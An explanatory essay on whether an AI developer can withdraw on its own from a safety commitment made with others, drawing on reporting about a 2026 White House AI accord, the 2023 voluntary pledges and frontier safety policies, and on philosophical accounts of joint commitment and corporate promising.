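# Can an AI developer withdraw, on its own, from a safety commitment it made with others?

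## What kinds of commitment have AI developers published, and what does retracting one mean?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have been publishing safety commitments since at least 2023. Some are policies a company wrote for itself, and others are pledges several companies made at a government's invitation. They include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, and stopping work on a model that turns out to be too risky. Companies have since weakened or dropped some of these commitments, and it is often unclear whether they were free to do so.

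On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page text on AI safety. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) gives its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The long extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) contain the words "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Neither those extracts nor the summary in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) includes an end date or a procedure for leaving.

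Whether one of the six companies could leave on its own in 2027 depends on what sort of commitment they made. If it is joint, as the title suggests, the company may need the agreement of the other five, or of the president. If the document instead contains six separate commitments, as "each of our companies" suggests, a company could perhaps end its own by announcing that it has done so.

### Who commits, and to whom

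A commitment here means a constraint on a party's later conduct that comes from what that party itself decided, said or signed. AI developers have made several kinds.

The simplest kind of commitment is a company's own policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets capability levels at which the company must strengthen its protections. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with policies of this type and found that all twelve policies had provisions for updating them. Each company therefore writes the rules for changing its own commitment.

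Companies can also make parallel commitments, in which several make the same pledge at the same time but each answers only for itself. The pledges the Biden White House brokered in 2023 seem to be parallel. Seven companies made theirs in July, and a second group followed in September with a closely similar text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The September list covers only models stronger than the best one that "the company making the commitment" already has, and any company may add commitments of its own. Apart from a shared forum for safety standards and some joint technical work, a company could do nearly everything on the list without the others.

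The 2026 accord is a pledge signed with a government, since both the president and the executives signed it. The distinction between this kind and the last is unclear. In July 2023 the administration announced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that it had "secured" the first seven companies' pledges. It therefore had some part in those pledges, even though the list is worded as something the companies do.

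Rivals can also match each other's pledges. One developer might announce that it will hold every new model for thirty days of outside testing, and a competitor might reply that it will do the same if the first one does. The reply might be an acceptance, which would give each company a claim on the other, or the competitor might only be copying the pledge. Companies have a reason to leave this unclear, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, as Crowell & Moring note.

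A commitment can also be an ordinary contract. The accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A developer's agreement with its auditor would be a contract between two named parties, normally with written terms for ending it.

| Kind | Example and maker | Addressee | Stated duration | Exit clause |
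|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The public, if anyone | Each version runs until the next | Provision for updating |
| Parallel pledges | Pledges that a second group of companies made in September 2023 | None named in the list | Companies "intend" them to last until similar regulations are in force | None |
| Pledge signed with a government | Six companies and the US president, 2026 accord | Unclear: each other, the president or the public | None reported | None reported |
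| Pledges matched between rivals | Two developers with the same testing pledge (invented case) | The rival, perhaps the public as well | Whatever each one announces | Perhaps the rival's failure to keep its side |
| Contract | A developer and the auditor it hires | Each other | The term of the contract | Usually a termination clause |

The addressee column matters most for what follows, because the addressee is the obvious candidate to release a company from its commitment. The addressee's identity is beyond dispute only in the last row.

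### Promise, release, lapse, breach, retraction

Suppose Ruth's neighbour Daniel has broken his leg, and on Sunday she decides to keep her Friday mornings free to drive him to physiotherapy. Her decision is already a modest *commitment*. It constrains how she fills her week, but nobody else has a say in it, and she can drop it by changing her mind.

On Monday she tells Daniel that she will drive him every Friday until the cast comes off, and he accepts. She has now made a *promise*. She is the promisor, and Daniel is the promisee, the person she owes the drives to. He now has the standing, which he lacked on Sunday, to call her at nine on Friday and demand to know where she is.

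The promise can end or fail in several ways. Daniel, to whom Ruth owes the drives, may free her from them by telling her that his sister has the car this month and she need not bother, which is a *release*. A *lapse* occurs if the cast comes off, because the promise then ends by its own terms without anyone saying so. Ruth commits a *breach* if she stays in bed on the second Friday, with the cast still on and no word from Daniel, because the promise is still in force and she has failed to do what it requires.

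Suppose instead that she writes to him on Thursday: "I'm not going to do the driving any more." This is a *retraction*, a declaration or act meant to end a commitment, whether or not it succeeds. If Daniel answers that this is fine, he has released her. If he objects, and only he can end the promise, then Ruth still owes him the drive on Friday. Staying at home would still be a breach, though her notice makes it less harmful by giving him time to book a taxi.

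The sentence about duration in the 2023 pledges seems to be a term for lapse, since the commitments run until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, much as Ruth's runs until the cast comes off. The verb "intend" makes this less clear, because someone can report an intention without promising to keep it. An exit clause states when and how a party may leave a commitment that would otherwise continue. The 2023 pledges have none. The updating provisions in companies' own policies come closest, though the power to revise a policy may differ from the power to abandon it.

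### Ways of backing out

A company that no longer wants to keep a commitment has a choice about how much anyone else will learn.

A developer can retract a commitment openly, as Ruth did on Thursday. The people affected then know about the retraction and can protest, agree to release the developer, or make other plans.

A developer can take down the text of a commitment without announcing it. If Ruth deletes Monday's message from her chat with Daniel, he may find it harder to prove what she wrote, but she still owes him the same drives. A missing page also does not necessarily mean that a developer has withdrawn. The 2023 pledges are now on an archived copy of the Biden White House's website because the administration changed, so the move is no evidence that any of the companies withdrew. The law discourages quiet deletion of some documents. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR,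 requires a large frontier developer to "clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety framework on its website and to comply with it.

A third route is to amend the text until little of the constraint remains, while the document keeps its title and its place on the website. Ruth would be doing this if she sent a new message saying she will drive Daniel "every Friday that suits". In July 2026 seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group worried about catastrophic risks from AI, complained of something similar. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts".

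The finding that the policies were "weakened" is partly a critic's judgement, since the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action and several of its reviewers share its concerns. But the reviewers worked largely from public material, and anyone can compare an old policy with a new one. Seven months earlier, METR had found conditions for halting development in all four companies' policies. The changes may have come after that, or the conditions may have survived in a softer form. This kind of retraction is hard to spot because a count of the policies that contain a halting condition doesn't distinguish strict conditions from ones with no real effect.

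The companies can fairly reply that their policies provided for updates, so nobody who read them could have expected them to stay fixed. But if Ruth had added on Monday that "times may change", Daniel would have been prepared for her to come at ten instead of nine, not for her to stop coming. Whether an updating provision covers the removal of a central promise depends on its wording and on what readers could reasonably take it to allow, and one answer seems unlikely to fit all twelve policies.

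Finally, a company can leave the text of its commitment unchanged and, without saying so, fail to do what it committed to do. Strictly, this is not a retraction, since the company has declared nothing and may even go on citing the commitment. It is also the hardest case to document. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one, so at least eight of the twenty were missing from the count. Some of these may have stopped building frontier models, or have published something that METR did not include, so an outsider cannot conclude from the gap alone that eight companies breached the commitment.

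Deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. The accord's signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, so anyone can ask on 1 January 2027 whether they did. The wording of a commitment also affects what counts as a breach. CNA reported that the White House said the companies "will aim to have" a board committee meet by 31 January 2027, so a company that tries to meet that date and misses it has arguably not breached the commitment.

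### Morally bound, legally bound, likely to comply

People who ask whether a pledge is "binding" may be asking whether the company would wrong someone by breaking it, whether a court or regulator could enforce it, or whether the company will in fact keep it. These questions can have different answers. Ruth has a moral obligation to Daniel that no court would enforce, and many drivers break the speed limit even though they have a legal duty to obey it.

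Some reporting on the accord confuses moral obligation with outside pressure. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, so it is fairly clear that the accord by itself does not bind the companies legally. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* says the president's phrase means, in practice, "a public commitment backed by political and reputational pressure". That helps explain why companies might comply, but not what it would mean for the accord to bind them morally. Pressure can push a company into things it has no obligation to do. And if the press lost interest in the accord tomorrow, the companies' incentives would change, but any obligations they have to each other or the public would stay the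 same.

Compliance is weak evidence that a commitment affects a company's behavior unless the company has to give something up to comply. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story published by NEPM, reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had promised them before. A company that carries on as before will comply with such a pledge whether or not it feels bound.

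Commitments also differ in how much they demand. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected in remarks to the BBC, relayed by MercoPress, that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". If she is right, the companies could be fully bound by the accord and still find it hard to breach, because they would judge their own compliance. Her objection concerns what the accord requires and leaves open whether a signatory may withdraw.

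### What "voluntary" settles

Nearly every description of these pledges calls them "voluntary". The word mostly means that the companies chose to make them, though many readers take it to mean that a company may stop whenever it likes. In 2023, for example, the White House wrote of commitments that the companies "have chosen to undertake immediately", which describes the decision to make them. Ruth's promise was voluntary too, since nobody made her offer, but that does not excuse her from keeping it on Friday morning.

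Making a commitment voluntarily counts in favour of an obligation to keep it. A promise extracted by threats may not bind, and the usual reason is that the promisor had no real choice. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that Trump "extracted" the accord from the executives. But Hindustan Times reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos came to the same White House meeting and did not sign. Refusing was evidently possible, so a signatory would have trouble arguing later that it had been forced.

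"Voluntary" can also imply a freedom to leave. Someone who volunteers at a soup kitchen can usually quit, and everyone involved understands that from the start. A company might argue that its pledge was voluntary in the same way. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a shared understanding about leaving, and the company would have to show that there was one. The evidence for the 2023 pledges is mixed. The companies described them as voluntary and, in the same paragraph, stated how long they intended them to last. Adding a duration would be odd if everyone already understood that the pledges could end at will, although a company that meant to bind itself would choose a stronger word than "intend". A right to leave would have to come from something more definite than the word "voluntary": a term in the text, an understanding that the other side shared, or the absence of anyone to whom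 the company owed performance in the first place.

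## Why might no party be able to leave a joint commitment alone?

Margaret Gilbert's *Joint Commitment* (2015) describes a kind of commitment that no party can leave on its own unless the parties have arranged for it. Because two or more people create the commitment together, they can only end it together. If a safety pledge is a commitment of this kind, a company cannot end it just by announcing its withdrawal.

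### From one person's decision to a joint commitment

Gilbert starts with a decision made by one person. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, then absent-mindedly walks the other way and criticises herself when she notices. Gilbert thinks the criticism is apt even if Sophia chose the cafe on a whim, because a decision gives the person who made it sufficient reason to act on it, other things being equal. Sophia ought to go to Cafe Rosso in a rational sense, which need not be a moral one. But she made the decision alone, so she can drop it by changing her mind. A developer that privately resolves to test its models for longer is in the same position.

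To form a joint commitment, two or more people must openly express to one another that they are each ready to be committed together in a particular way. It must also be common knowledge among them that everyone has done so, which means roughly that each knows it, each knows that the others know it, and so on. If Bob asks Lily "Shall we dance?" and she answers "Yes! Let's", that exchange is enough to create a joint commitment.

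Parties can form a joint commitment without an explicit agreement. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, imagines that Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together. They exchange pleased glances and start working out the details, and from then on they share an intention to go.

Gilbert rejects the reading that Bob is making a conditional offer to dance if Lily will, with good reason. *Joint Action Lecture 04*, Butterfill's lecture notes, relays the philosopher Abraham Roth's point that if Bob is committed to a walk only on condition that Sue is, and Sue only on condition that Bob is, then Bob's commitment depends on itself. It isn't clear that either of them has committed to anything. A developer that answers a rival's pledge with "we will if they will" may have the same problem. To commit jointly, the two developers would have to express to each other a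 readiness to bind both of them at once.

The parties to a joint commitment are committed "as one". Gilbert explains this as a commitment to combine their actions so that they act, as far as possible, like a single body with the goal or plan in question. This doesn't require a group mind. Each party also acquires an individual commitment to do its share in combination with the others. This individual commitment looks like Sophia's, but no party can drop it alone because no party created it alone.

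### What the parties can demand of each other

A joint commitment also gives each party what Gilbert calls demand-rights, the standing to demand that the others do their part and to rebuke them if they fail. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Gilbert gives the example of José and Marta, who are walking to the bank together when José stops. Marta is in a position to tell him to get moving, but a passer-by who sees him stop is not obviously in that position.

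Marta has this standing because she co-authored the commitment. She helped settle what José ought to do, so she can call him to order. Gilbert also explains this standing in terms of ownership, drawing on an idea from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. To demand something in this sense is to demand it as one's own, and people who commit jointly have put their "dibs" on one another's future actions. A robber can order a passer-by at gunpoint to hand over money but has no such claim to it.

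A party cannot simply leave a joint commitment because the parties made it together, whereas Sophia could cancel her decision because she was the one who made it. Suppose Queenie and Rom are walking along a dusty road to shop in a nearby town, and halfway there Queenie announces that she is going no further. Rom will probably think that she can't just decide that, though he would have reacted differently if she had asked whether he minded. Gilbert draws her concurrence condition from cases like this. Unless there are special background understandings, all the parties must concur before anyone can change or rescind what they share, and before one of them can be released from taking part.

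A company needs the other parties' agreement to change the terms of a joint arrangement, just as it does to leave.

### Exits the parties agreed beforehand

The concurrence condition is a default that the parties can replace. Suppose Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along talking, on the understanding that they will continue for as long as it suits them both. Gilbert thinks Patty can stop whenever she likes, because her freedom to stop is part of what they are doing together. A volunteer who quits a soup kitchen is probably in the same position.

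The parties can also agree explicitly that one of them may leave. In another version of the shopping trip, Queenie gets Rom to agree before they set out that she may stop at any time. Gilbert treats Rom as having concurred in advance with whatever Queenie later decides. An exit clause is therefore consistent with Gilbert's rule, since everyone who signs it has already consented to a later exit.

Parties can also authorize someone to decide for all of them. In Gilbert's example, Jane tells her husband Tom to decide where they go, and Tom says "Okay!" His later choice can then commit them both. Signatories to a pledge could presumably authorize a ministry or a secretariat in the same way to excuse one of them from it.

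If a commitment's text doesn't cover withdrawal, the default is that no party can leave alone. A company's private assumption that it could leave would not change this, because the other parties never agreed that it could.

Gilbert's other qualification is that two-person commitments have special features when it comes to ending them. For example, if Rom has made clear from the start that he is ready to call off the trip whenever Queenie is, she can in effect end the commitment by herself. In a group of four, a member who wants to leave needs the consent of all three others, and the same statement from one of them gives only one of those consents.

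### Having standing and being justified

Marta has the standing to demand that José keep walking, but that alone doesn't make it right for her to demand it. There may be gentler ways to get him moving again, and perhaps she should first ask what is wrong. Gilbert gives a more extreme example, in which Queenie is so sensitive to criticism that a rebuke would cause a grave physical crisis. Rom would have the standing to rebuke her, but in most circumstances it would be wrong to do so.

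The distinction can also favor the person leaving. Gilbert accepts that someone may be morally permitted, or even required, to stop without the others' agreement. On her account, though, a mere preference for doing something else can't outweigh a joint commitment. She also notes that people who cannot go on usually announce it rather than ask permission, and that saying "I can't" is powerful whether or not it is honest. Companies have obvious reasons to say they can't keep a pledge when keeping it is only inconvenient.

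Gilbert also thinks that coerced and immoral agreements create obligations, which many readers will not want to accept. Suppose a man threatens to blow up his neighbour's house unless the neighbour agrees to play tennis with him tomorrow, and the neighbour says yes. Gilbert thinks the neighbour now owes him the game. The neighbour may still be entitled to stay at home, all things considered, and the man may not be entitled to complain. Likewise, she thinks people who plan something evil together owe each other their parts in it, although none of them should do it. She can hold this because, in her sense, owing someone an action means that they have the standing to demand it, not that one morally ought to do it.

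On this account, "binding" is weaker than it first seems. A company that signed a joint pledge under pressure could not say that it had never been committed, but it could argue, perhaps correctly, that other considerations outweighed the commitment.

### Four signatories and one that wants to leave

Suppose developers A, B and C and a ministry, M, sign a text in January. Each developer is to give outside testers sixty days with every new model before releasing it, and M is to supply the testers. By 1 March, A is behind schedule and wants to withdraw. What A must do to withdraw depends on what the four of them created by signing.

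| What the signatories created | Consents A needs | When A is free | Who can demand the tests until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel commitments | None | As soon as it retracts | Nobody |
| Promises to M alone | One: M | When M agrees | M |
| A joint commitment | Three: B, C and M | When the last of them agrees | B, C and M |
| A joint commitment with a 90-day exit clause | None | 30 May, if it gives notice on 1 March | B, C and M |

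If the commitments are parallel, B and C may still think badly of A, particularly if they delayed their own models because they expected A to do the same. But A did not need their permission. If each developer made its promise to M alone, M can release A from its promise and still hold B and C to their tests. B's objection would then carry no more weight than the passer-by's did when José stopped.

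Without an exit clause, A can leave a joint commitment only if B, C and M all agree, so A is still committed if B alone refuses. The exit clause removes B's veto, but A must give everyone ninety days' notice, and during that time B can demand that A hand over a model A plans to release in April. A letter of withdrawal sent on 1 March would therefore free A at once if the commitments were parallel, but would do nothing by itself if they were joint and had no exit clause.

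A might also act while it is still bound by the commitment. Say its new model contains a fix for a flaw that criminals are using to break into hospitals, and B won't agree to a shorter test. A may well be justified in releasing the model. B would still have standing to object, but would probably be wrong to do so. Falling behind schedule is a much worse excuse, because then A just has a strong preference for shipping sooner.

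### Bratman's alternative

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains acting together without appealing to joint commitment. In his 1993 account, as Gilbert reports it, two people intend to do something together when they meet three conditions, none of which includes an obligation. Each intends that they do it; each intends that they do it because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together; and all of this is common knowledge between them.

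Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, argues that a joint commitment and a shared intention of Bratman's kind require much the same of people while they last: to persist through difficulty, help each other and be flexible about who does what. They differ in how they end. Any party can end a shared intention at will by ceasing to intend its part, whereas a joint commitment lasts until the parties fulfil it or agree to end it. So if A, B, C and M merely shared an intention, A could end it alone by changing its mind.

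On Bratman's view, A can still owe the others something. People who plan together often make promises, give assurances or encourage others to rely on them, and he thinks these acts can create obligations. *Joint Action Lecture 04* describes the dispute as being about whether the obligations are extrinsic to a shared intention, as Bratman holds, or intrinsic to it, as Gilbert holds.

Bratman's best-known counterexample is a pair of duet singers. Both value the singing, but each publicly reserves the right to change her mind, and they understand that neither has promised anything. They seem to share an intention and to owe each other nothing. Gilbert replies that the singers have made a side-agreement that lets each act as if she had no obligations. This reply is a bit convenient, since she could give it for almost any case in which people feel free to leave. On either view, though, a signatory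 may leave if it openly reserved the right to do so and its partners accepted this.

Gilbert gives two arguments that the obligations don't come from reliance. First, expectations and reliance come after the shared intention, but Rom can object to Queenie's stopping simply because they are on their way to the shops. Second, a moral principle about expectations people have raised, such as the one the philosopher Thomas Scanlon proposed to explain why breaking promises is wrong, would show at most that Queenie ought to keep walking, not that Rom in particular is entitled to demand it.

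Matthew Kopec and Miller (2018) raise a different objection in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*. They imagine a shop manager who picks two strangers for a promotion and offers each a $500 gift certificate if they can bring her four ingredients for an ice cream sundae within twenty seconds. The ingredients are on opposite sides of the shop, and the buzzer sounds before the strangers can speak, but they run in different directions and succeed. Kopec and Miller say that the two have acted together, yet if one had wandered off to do her ordinary shopping, the other would have had no standing to rebuke her. For readers who feel that he would have, they suggest replacing the certificate with a mention over the loudspeaker, and the feeling does then seem to fade.

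The example is persuasive, and it limits what an outsider can infer from coordinated behaviour. If A, B and C had each begun sixty-day tests after seeing the others do it, without communicating, an outsider could not conclude from their matching conduct that A needed anyone's permission to stop.

In Kopec and Miller's other case, volunteers publicly agree to build a bridge for their government in wartime, but each is secretly a conscientious objector who means to botch the work. Kopec and Miller think the volunteers obviously share no intention to build the bridge, even though Gilbert must apparently count them as jointly committed to building it. One possible reply is that the volunteers were never really ready to commit, since Gilbert requires readiness to be real as well as expressed. Kopec and Miller answer with a version in which the volunteers meant to build the bridge at first and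 decided to sabotage it after learning that the war was unjust.

If the case succeeds, it breaks the link between joint commitment and shared intention, but it doesn't show that the volunteers were free to abandon what they had publicly agreed. Smith even considers it a strength of Gilbert's theory that it allows someone to sign up to a plan while disapproving of it and hoping it fails. A company that joined a pledge mainly for the publicity could be in that position, and losing interest would not release it from the pledge.

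All of this depends heavily on what people find natural to say about walks and duets. *Joint Action Lecture 04* notes that Gilbert relies on informal observation and her own sense of the matter, and it concludes that her dispute with Bratman will be hard to settle. Its view is close to that of Roth, who suggests that someone might be noncommittal about a walk with a companion who could turn out to be irritable. That seems right about walks, but the objection has less force against a signed text, because Bratman also accepts that agreements and promises create obligations. The choice between Gilbert's and Bratman's theories matters most where companies have gradually adopted a common practice without ever agreeing to it.

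### Is it too strict to require everyone's consent?

Several philosophers find the concurrence condition implausible. Andersen and Andersen's *The Impersistence of Joint Commitments* lists Roth, David Schweikard and Hans Bernhard Schmid among them. Of the four signatories, B competes with A and profits from every week A loses. Under this condition, B can refuse consent to A's withdrawal for as long as it likes, and C and M cannot stop it.

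Tossut (2015), in *On Acting Because of a Joint Commitment*, goes further and doubts that rational parties would ever ask for or give permission to leave. She uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In her version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −3.

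Suppose A and B are the players, and testing counts as cooperating. If A cares only about its own score, it should skip the test without asking, because a request would warn B. If A reasons from the group's point of view, it has no wish to leave, because the total is 4 when both test, 0 when only one does, and 2 when neither does. B also has no reason to let A leave. If B is selfish, it should refuse permission and then skip its own test. If it reasons from the group's point of view, it should refuse because the total would fall.

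Tossut argues against the idea that a joint commitment replaces the parties' own preferences as their motive. Gilbert has since written that personal inclinations survive alongside the commitment, though Tossut doubts that this fits Gilbert's theory. The payoffs in the game are also fixed, whereas people usually ask to leave because something has changed. If testing had become so expensive that the group as a whole was better off without A's part in it, a group-minded B would have a reason to agree. But when the payoffs stay the same, Tossut's argument describes competitors fairly well, because B can release A but will rarely want to.

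Andersen and Andersen defend the condition that no party can rescind a joint commitment alone by distinguishing rescission, which requires everyone's agreement, from dissolution, which can happen without it. For example, suppose Alex, Brian and Corinne jointly commit to making lasagna bolognese at Brian's house that night, but a violent storm makes the roads dangerous. Nobody would blame Alex and Corinne for staying at home, even though Brian has not released them.

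One possible explanation is that they had committed on the unspoken condition that it was safe, so the storm itself ended the commitment. Andersen and Andersen reject this. If Alex lived in Brian's building, the two of them could still cook and the commitment would survive, so whether Corinne violated it by staying at home would depend on where Alex happened to live. Gilbert has also written that the parties can keep a joint commitment in existence "through whatever changes in the circumstances".

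They propose a less direct way for the commitment to end. Because Alex and Corinne can't reasonably get to Brian, he is morally obliged to waive his right to rebuke them. Knowing this, Alex and Corinne stay at home, which still violates the commitment but also dissolves it, since Brian has nobody left to cook with. If they had a storm-proof vehicle, they would have to use it. If the lasagna was for twenty children at a birthday party, whom Brian could not feed alone, they would have to try much harder to find a safe way over.

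A commitment can also partly end. Suppose the guests arrive, the meat has spoiled and all the shops are closed. The commitment to make lasagna bolognese is over, but Andersen and Andersen think that an underlying, more general commitment to cook together survives. Brian could fairly object if the other two went straight home, and if he found vegetables in the fridge, they should probably make a vegetable lasagna.

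This helps A less than it might hope. If M's laboratory burned down, the others should not blame A for failing to send it a model, but A would still be committed to some form of outside testing and would have to look for another laboratory. A's being behind schedule gives B no moral reason to waive anything. The number of parties matters too. Brian was left without cooks, but B and C can go on testing their own models after A stops, so A's failure doesn't obviously dissolve the joint commitment. Andersen and Andersen also concede that the mechanism works only when everyone can see that a rebuke would be out of place. In less clear cases, they expect people to ask permission or reconsider the commitment together, which the concurrence condition already required.

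### What one party's breach does to the others

Suppose A does not ask and releases a model in April without the sixty days of testing. If that breach ended the commitment, A would have freed itself by breaking its word, even though it could not do so by giving notice, and B and C would be free as well.

According to Andersen and Andersen, Gilbert leans towards a different answer, that a breach generally lets the remaining parties void a joint commitment but does not void it immediately. B, C and M could end the commitment, presumably by agreeing to do so, but until they did, they and A would all remain committed.

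When one of only two parties violates a commitment, however, the other can void it alone. Sometimes the other party is released without having to void it. In Gilbert's example, X and Y commit to a plan on which X goes to the beach with Y today and Y goes to the cinema with X tomorrow. If X doesn't turn up at the beach, Y no longer has to go to the cinema. Andersen and Andersen say that this automatic release occurs in two-party cases where each person has effectively only one thing to do. Gilbert has written that the effect of a violation needs careful consideration, so this part of the theory is unfinished.

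The four signatories' situation seems different from that of the pair at the beach, because the duty to test returns with every new model, B and C can still perform it, and M still wants them to. Their commitment therefore seems better described as "voidable". This can be hard on B, however, which may have signed only because the commitment would also slow A down, and which must now persuade C and M before it can stop testing.

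### Does a joint commitment add anything to an agreement?

In *Joint Commitment*, a review of Gilbert's 2014 book of the same title, Seumas Miller questions whether her central notion of joint commitment is needed. He doesn't see how expressions of readiness add up to a commitment. If A tells B that it is ready to commit to something, B learns that A is ready, but A has not yet committed to anything. *Joint Action Lecture 04* similarly objects that people who have all said they are ready to lift a table have not yet lifted it.

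Gilbert answers that the parties openly express readiness to create the commitment together, and that once everyone has done so, nothing more is needed. This restates the claim more than it explains it. Still, a commitment is not much like a physical object such as a table. People make promises by speaking, and as Smith observes, nobody complains that philosophers have failed to say what the state of having promised is made of. Miller's doubt has more force against vague corporate language. A developer that declares itself "ready to work with others on safety" has probably only reported its readiness.

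Miller also thinks joint commitment is superfluous where there is an agreement. In Gilbert's example, Ned and Olive agree to hike to the top of a hill, and then each privately gives up the plan. Miller argues that if they still owe each other something, the obvious source is the agreement, and the obligation is an ordinary moral one. Gilbert replies that an agreement is itself a joint commitment to endorse a plan as a body. She says this explains why the parties to any agreement can make demands of each other, whatever they agreed to do. Miller would not accept that as an advantage, because he thinks people who take part in a totalitarian government should acquire no commitments, rather than commitments that morality then overrides.

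A would gain little if Miller is right. If the four signatories had made an ordinary agreement in which each promised the tests to all the others, A would owe the tests to B, C and M, and would still need a release from each to be entirely free. The difference is that B could give up its own claim and leave A answerable only to C and M, whereas under a joint commitment B's consent changes nothing until C and M also consent.

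## Can a company promise something to the public, and who could release it?

When A signed a text with B, C and M, it knew whom to ask if it wanted to leave. Most companies' own safety policies have no other signatory. Suppose A signs nothing and posts one sentence on its website: "We promise the public that outside testers will have sixty days with every new model before we release it." Two years later, A wants to stop. If the sentence was a promise, A needs a release from whoever it owes the tests to, just as Ruth needed one from Daniel. But philosophers developed most of their accounts of promising for individuals like Ruth and Daniel, not for a company addressing the public.

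### Can a company promise anything?

The argument that a company can make a promise starts from the claim that some groups are agents. In *Five elements of group agency*, which builds on a 2011 book he wrote with Christian List, Pettit (2023) counts a group as an agent if it can reliably pursue its goals across a range of situations, guided by its beliefs about them. Strangers who form a chain to reach a drowning child act together, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. A company has procedures that determine how it would act in different situations. Its members go along with an authorised "voice", and what that voice declares becomes the company's view.

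The company's view can differ from what most of its members think. In Pettit's example, three people vote on two claims and then on both together. Suppose they are A's directors. Two of them think that outside testing would catch dangerous flaws, and two think that A can afford sixty days of it, but only one thinks both. A majority therefore supports each claim, but a majority also rejects the combination, and no agent could sensibly act on all three results. The directors have to reverse one of them, which leaves A with a view that most of them voted against. Pettit concludes that such a group has a mind of its own.

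A group with a voice can also commit itself. Someone who reports an intention and then fails to act on it can say that she misread her own mind or that she changed it. A company can't use the first excuse, because its official statement creates the intention. It can give up the second by making a pledge, and it may want to because it gains from being trusted. In a footnote, however, Pettit says he uses "commitment" in the game theorists' sense, in which people who stake money on their words are committed to them. If A is committed in this sense, it would lose something by changing its mind, but it wouldn't necessarily wrong anyone.

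In *Collectives’ and Individuals’ Obligations*, Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015) defend parity, the moral claim that groups can have the same kinds of obligation as individuals and that these obligations count for as much. On their account, a group promises in two steps. First, the group uses its decision procedure to decide to commit itself and to choose someone to announce the decision. Then that person announces it, acting within her role and partly because of the decision. The group's human members can recognise moral reasons, so they can design a procedure that takes those reasons into account.

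One objection is that promising requires a mind. Ruth understood that Daniel would count on her and meant to bind herself, but a company like A may be unable to understand or intend anything. Pettit, like Collins and Lawford-Smith, treats beliefs and intentions as whatever plays the right role in producing an agent's behaviour. On their view, a company with working procedures has them. Readers who think that intending something requires consciousness will not accept this.

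A related worry is that A can't feel guilt or understand what it is to let someone down. Collins and Lawford-Smith set feelings aside and claim only that groups have obligations to act. They also concede that some groups cannot recognise moral reasons, and they exclude those groups from their claim, as they do psychopaths. An awkward result is that A might be unable to owe anyone anything if its founders had designed its board procedure to consider only profit. Presumably the founders would then be answerable for that themselves.

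The promise seems to be A's, rather than that of the executives who posted the sentence. If it were theirs, it would leave with them, and it would be strange if A's sixty-day promise ended on the day its chief executive resigned. Lovett and Riedener, in *Group agents and moral status*, make the corresponding point about promises made to organisations. If you sign a contract with Oxford to set up a graduate programme, you still owe it to the university after everyone who dealt with you has gone.

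Accepting this doesn't require believing that companies have minds. Lovett and Riedener conclude that organisations have no moral claims of their own, and that we should keep promises to them out of respect for their members. On a similar view of promises made *by* companies, whoever runs A now has to keep A's promises because of what they owe to people outside it. On either view, A's sentence can create an obligation that survives a change of staff, and the rest of the argument depends only on that.

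### Why would the promise bind A?

Theories of why promises bind disagree about A. On one theory, people have a power to give others authority over what they do, and they use it when they promise. Once Ruth has promised, Daniel decides whether she drives on Friday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that the philosopher Joseph Raz justified this power by its value to the people who have it, since it gives them more control over their lives and helps them cooperate. Raz added that institutions need a somewhat different justification. That seems right, because A has no life to shape. Its power to promise is presumably valuable because of what other people can do once they can hold A to its word.

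David Owens, who also treats promising as a power, thinks people often want authority over what others do for its own sake, not just to help predict it. This fits the public's interest in A quite well, since people may want a say in whether A tests a dangerous product, and not just a forecast that it will. But the public has to be able to use that authority. The encyclopedia reports James S. Taylor's objection that Owens's view can't accommodate promisees who are dead or absent, and a scattered public may be in a similar position.

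Scanlon's account rests on assurance. Suppose A deliberately leads a hospital to expect the tests, knowing that the hospital wants to be sure of them, and both sides understand this. Then A must carry out the tests unless the hospital releases it or A has some special justification. The hospital doesn't have to show a loss. On a stricter version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Judith Jarvis Thomson, a breach wrongs only people who relied on the promise and suffered for it. Either way, A owes the tests to particular people. Scanlon discusses an uncomfortable consequence through the case of a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If the obligation comes from the expectation, a company with a bad enough record could make promises that don't bind it.

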